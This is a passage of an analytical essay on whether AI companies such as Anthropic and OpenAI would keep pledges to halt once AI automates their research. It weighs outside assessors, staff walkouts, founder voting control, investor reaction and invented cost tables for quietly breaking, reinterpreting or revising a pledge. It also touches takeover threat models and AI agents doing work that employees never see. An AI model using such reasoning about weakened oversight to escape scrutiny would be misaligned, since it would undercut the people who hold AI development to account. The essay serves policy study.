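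### Whether outsiders would find out

Outsiders who look only at released models could easily miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by those models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. This is much harder to argue if one includes the company's unreleased models.

Anthropic gave METR unusual access from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and the dates when models became available to most employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

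This access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. Its public report in August had put the speed-up below a factor of 2, but according to Brinsa the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", so readers of the public version could not tell how close the call was.

METR has also shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes METR's findings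 can presumably offer it less next time.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors may also make it harder for the company to break a safety pledge secretly. They publish independently, but OpenAI agrees on the scope of each assessment with them, and can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. An assessor who studies one part of the company might not notice what another part is doing.

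In the model, such access mainly raises the chance of detecting a quiet breach. It does less to stop a company from reinterpreting its pledge. Suppose OpenAI's pace of research seemed to have reached its fivefold threshold, but different assumptions gave figures from three to six. The company could choose the assumptions that kept it below five, and critics would have trouble proving it wrong if the best evidence was secret. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors may well be justified, and this reason for secrecy will get stronger as automated research becomes more powerful.

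Selling shares may help outsiders more, because companies that mislead investors risk lawsuits and so have reason to disclose things they might otherwise keep quiet. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" its research-automation threshold, and within days told investors that it had.

### When researchers become replaceable

Staff have been the most powerful enforcers so far, and automation threatens that power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, so people could restrain them by refusing it. If AI can do the work, leaders no longer need that cooperation. The paper is mainly about groups seizing political power, but automation could also remove this check on the leaders of an AI company.

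How quickly this happens depends on how AI speeds up research. Suppose a fifth of a company's researchers quit over a broken promise, and that progress grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes.

Suppose a fifth of an AI company's researchers leave, and its rate of progress is proportional to the square root of its research labour. If AI makes each researcher ten times as fast, the company loses a fifth of its research labour and progress slows by about 11%. If AI agents instead work on their own and do nine times as much as all the human researchers combined, the company still has a tenfold boost, but the departures remove only 2% of its labour and slow progress by about 1%.

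AI at Anthropic seems much closer to helping researchers than to replacing them. Cotra compares the boost to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which means researchers are still needed. METR found that AI was mainly helping people with their research, although staff described early signs of more independent work in parts of model training. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

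Researchers' leverage may therefore be near its peak. Losing 11% of progress hurts a company more when it is progressing twice as fast as before, and the people who can judge which experiments are worth running are still hard to replace. Later, the company might need only a handful of them. Those few would have enormous leverage, but managers could choose them for their loyalty or pay them enough to stay.

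Staff could lose much of their leverage once AI can do their work. Anthropic's own threshold can be met by models that could replace all of its research staff at up to five times the cost. If those staff cost $2 billion a year (an invented figure) and all of them quit, Anthropic could replace them for up to $10 billion a year. The extra $8 billion would be only 0.4% of a $2 trillion valuation. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave the board with almost no company.

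A smaller workforce also means fewer potential witnesses to a broken pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". An engineer who sets up an experiment may notice that it breaks a pledge and tell someone, but if an AI agent sets it up, employees may never see it.

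Staff who want to use their leverage would therefore do better to state their conditions early. A threat to resign if the company breaks its promise at full automation may have little effect by then. If staff secure a promise of outside oversight or a binding agreement while the company still needs them, it could last after their leverage is gone.

### Late punishment and founder control

A penalty may also arrive too late to change the company's decision. METR's review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, a company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. Staff, customers and officials would then need more time to respond. California's lawsuit over OpenAI's July breach, for example, took until mid-November.

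Klein and Leffler's sellers stay honest because they expect a long future in business. Such a future also means little to a company that thinks the first to automate AI research will win everything. It would see no point in protecting its reputation for a future in which it had already lost. If it won, it could hope that customers who wanted the best AI would forgive its broken promise.

Shareholders could in principle replace managers who put the business at risk, but not easily at Anthropic. The company published its share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic warns in it that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Fortune reported in October that the seven co-founders hold a single special share carrying 50.1% of the vote on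 almost everything except the election of most directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses those directors, but Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Founder control could strengthen or weaken a promise. It protects leaders who want to halt from shareholders who would rather make money. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so a fall in the share price should matter less to them personally. But founder control also protects leaders who want to break a promise, and they may care less if investors respond by selling shares. Whether the promise held would depend heavily on what a few people believed at the time.

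The prospectus also warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline". It says the dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Investors could reasonably conclude that a safety promise can cost the company money whether or not it keeps the promise.

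Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has to balance profit against its public mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the dangers and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

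Investors do not seem to have minded the news about automated research. Ten days after Anthropic told them it had met its threshold, MIT Technology Review was describing Anthropic's share sale as a blockbuster, according to Newsroom America. Some may even have seen the news as a reason to buy.

### Why higher stakes could strengthen the pressure

This analysis has so far assumed that people would respond to a broken promise to halt much as they did to earlier broken promises. They could react very differently if a company automated its research without the safeguards it had promised and many people thought this might kill them. Few people outside OpenAI had a strong personal reason to care about the computing power promised to the Superalignment team.

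The research on pollution suggests that companies lose little reputation when they harm strangers. But breaking an AI safety pledge could also harm the company's own staff, investors, suppliers and regulators. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk. An employee who expects to leave one day might tolerate a broken promise about somebody else's budget, but perhaps not one that endangers their children.

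Officials have much stronger tools than a $1 million fine. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, and a government could try to stop a training run with emergency powers like those the Pentagon threatened to use in February. Companies that sell chips, electricity or data-centre space could also refuse to supply an AI developer, and AI agents can't replace these suppliers as easily as they replace researchers.

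Lifland's team responded to METR's figures by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, including information that METR had to leave out.

The costs of breaking a pledge could jump suddenly, and a company that judged them by its experience in 2024 would then badly underestimate them. This is the best reason to think that informal enforcement might work once AI automates AI research, even though it failed with promises that were less costly to break.

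However, people have to agree on the danger before they can act together. The wide range of METR's estimates suggests that Holden Karnofsky's "grey zone", in which nobody can prove the risk either low or high, could last a long time. Officials may also want the technology more than they fear it. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Suppliers also have reasons to hesitate, because a company that halts may stop buying from them, and some of Anthropic's suppliers have invested in it.

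Higher stakes can therefore increase both what a company gains by breaking a safety pledge and what it loses. Fear probably does most to make a company keep its pledge when it leads governments or rivals to act before the company has to decide, because a company that already has a decisive lead may no longer need their goodwill.

### Two scenarios

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has promised to halt when AI can do all of its research. It reaches that point and expects the halt to last six months. In the first scenario its rivals keep going, and in the second they halt too, under shared limits of the kind OpenAI's leaders proposed in November. The figures in this example are invented.

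If rivals keep going, the halt costs the company $200 billion, mostly because it falls behind. If they halt too, the company keeps its position and loses only $40 billion from delayed products. Either way, the halt lowers by two percentage points the chance that the company's own AI destroys the business. That reduction is worth 2% × $1 trillion = $20 billion to the company's owners.

| Invented figures | Rivals keep going | Rivals halt too |
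| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of halting | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| Accident losses avoided | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| **G, the gain from escaping the promise** | **$180 billion** | **$20 billion** |
| Cost of a quiet breach | 60% × $150 billion = $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Cost of reinterpretation | 50% × $60 billion = $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of open revision | $40 billion | $40 billion |
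| What the company does | Reinterprets the promise | Keeps the promise |

The two scenarios differ only in what the rivals do, and that difference reverses the result. Both assume that staff, customers and officials impose the same costs. In practice, these groups might punish a company more for abandoning a shared halt, which would strengthen the promise further.

As in the earlier example, better outside scrutiny would at most lead the company in the first scenario to revise its promise instead of reinterpreting it. The company would halt only if each of the three ways out of the promise cost it more than $180 billion.

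A large enough walkout could set a company back as far as a six-month halt, provided that the company still needed its researchers. Under the square-root formula, permanently losing half of them would slow progress by 29%, so the setback would take about 20 months to get that large. Losing 97%, the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, would take a little over seven months to have the same effect. But if AI agents were already doing nine-tenths of the work on their own, losing every researcher would slow progress by only about 5%.

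The length of the halt matters too. If G grows evenly at $30 billion a month, the company in the first scenario would still keep a promise to halt for less than a month. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August would have been short enough.

The result also depends on how much risk one company would remove by halting alone. For G to fall below $30 billion while rivals keep going, the halt would have to reduce the chance of losing the company by more than 17 percentage points. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and one company's halt could remove only part of that risk if its rivals continued. But this calculation counts only the owners' losses. A chief executive who also counted everyone else's lives might halt for a much smaller reduction in risk, whatever the penalties for going ahead.
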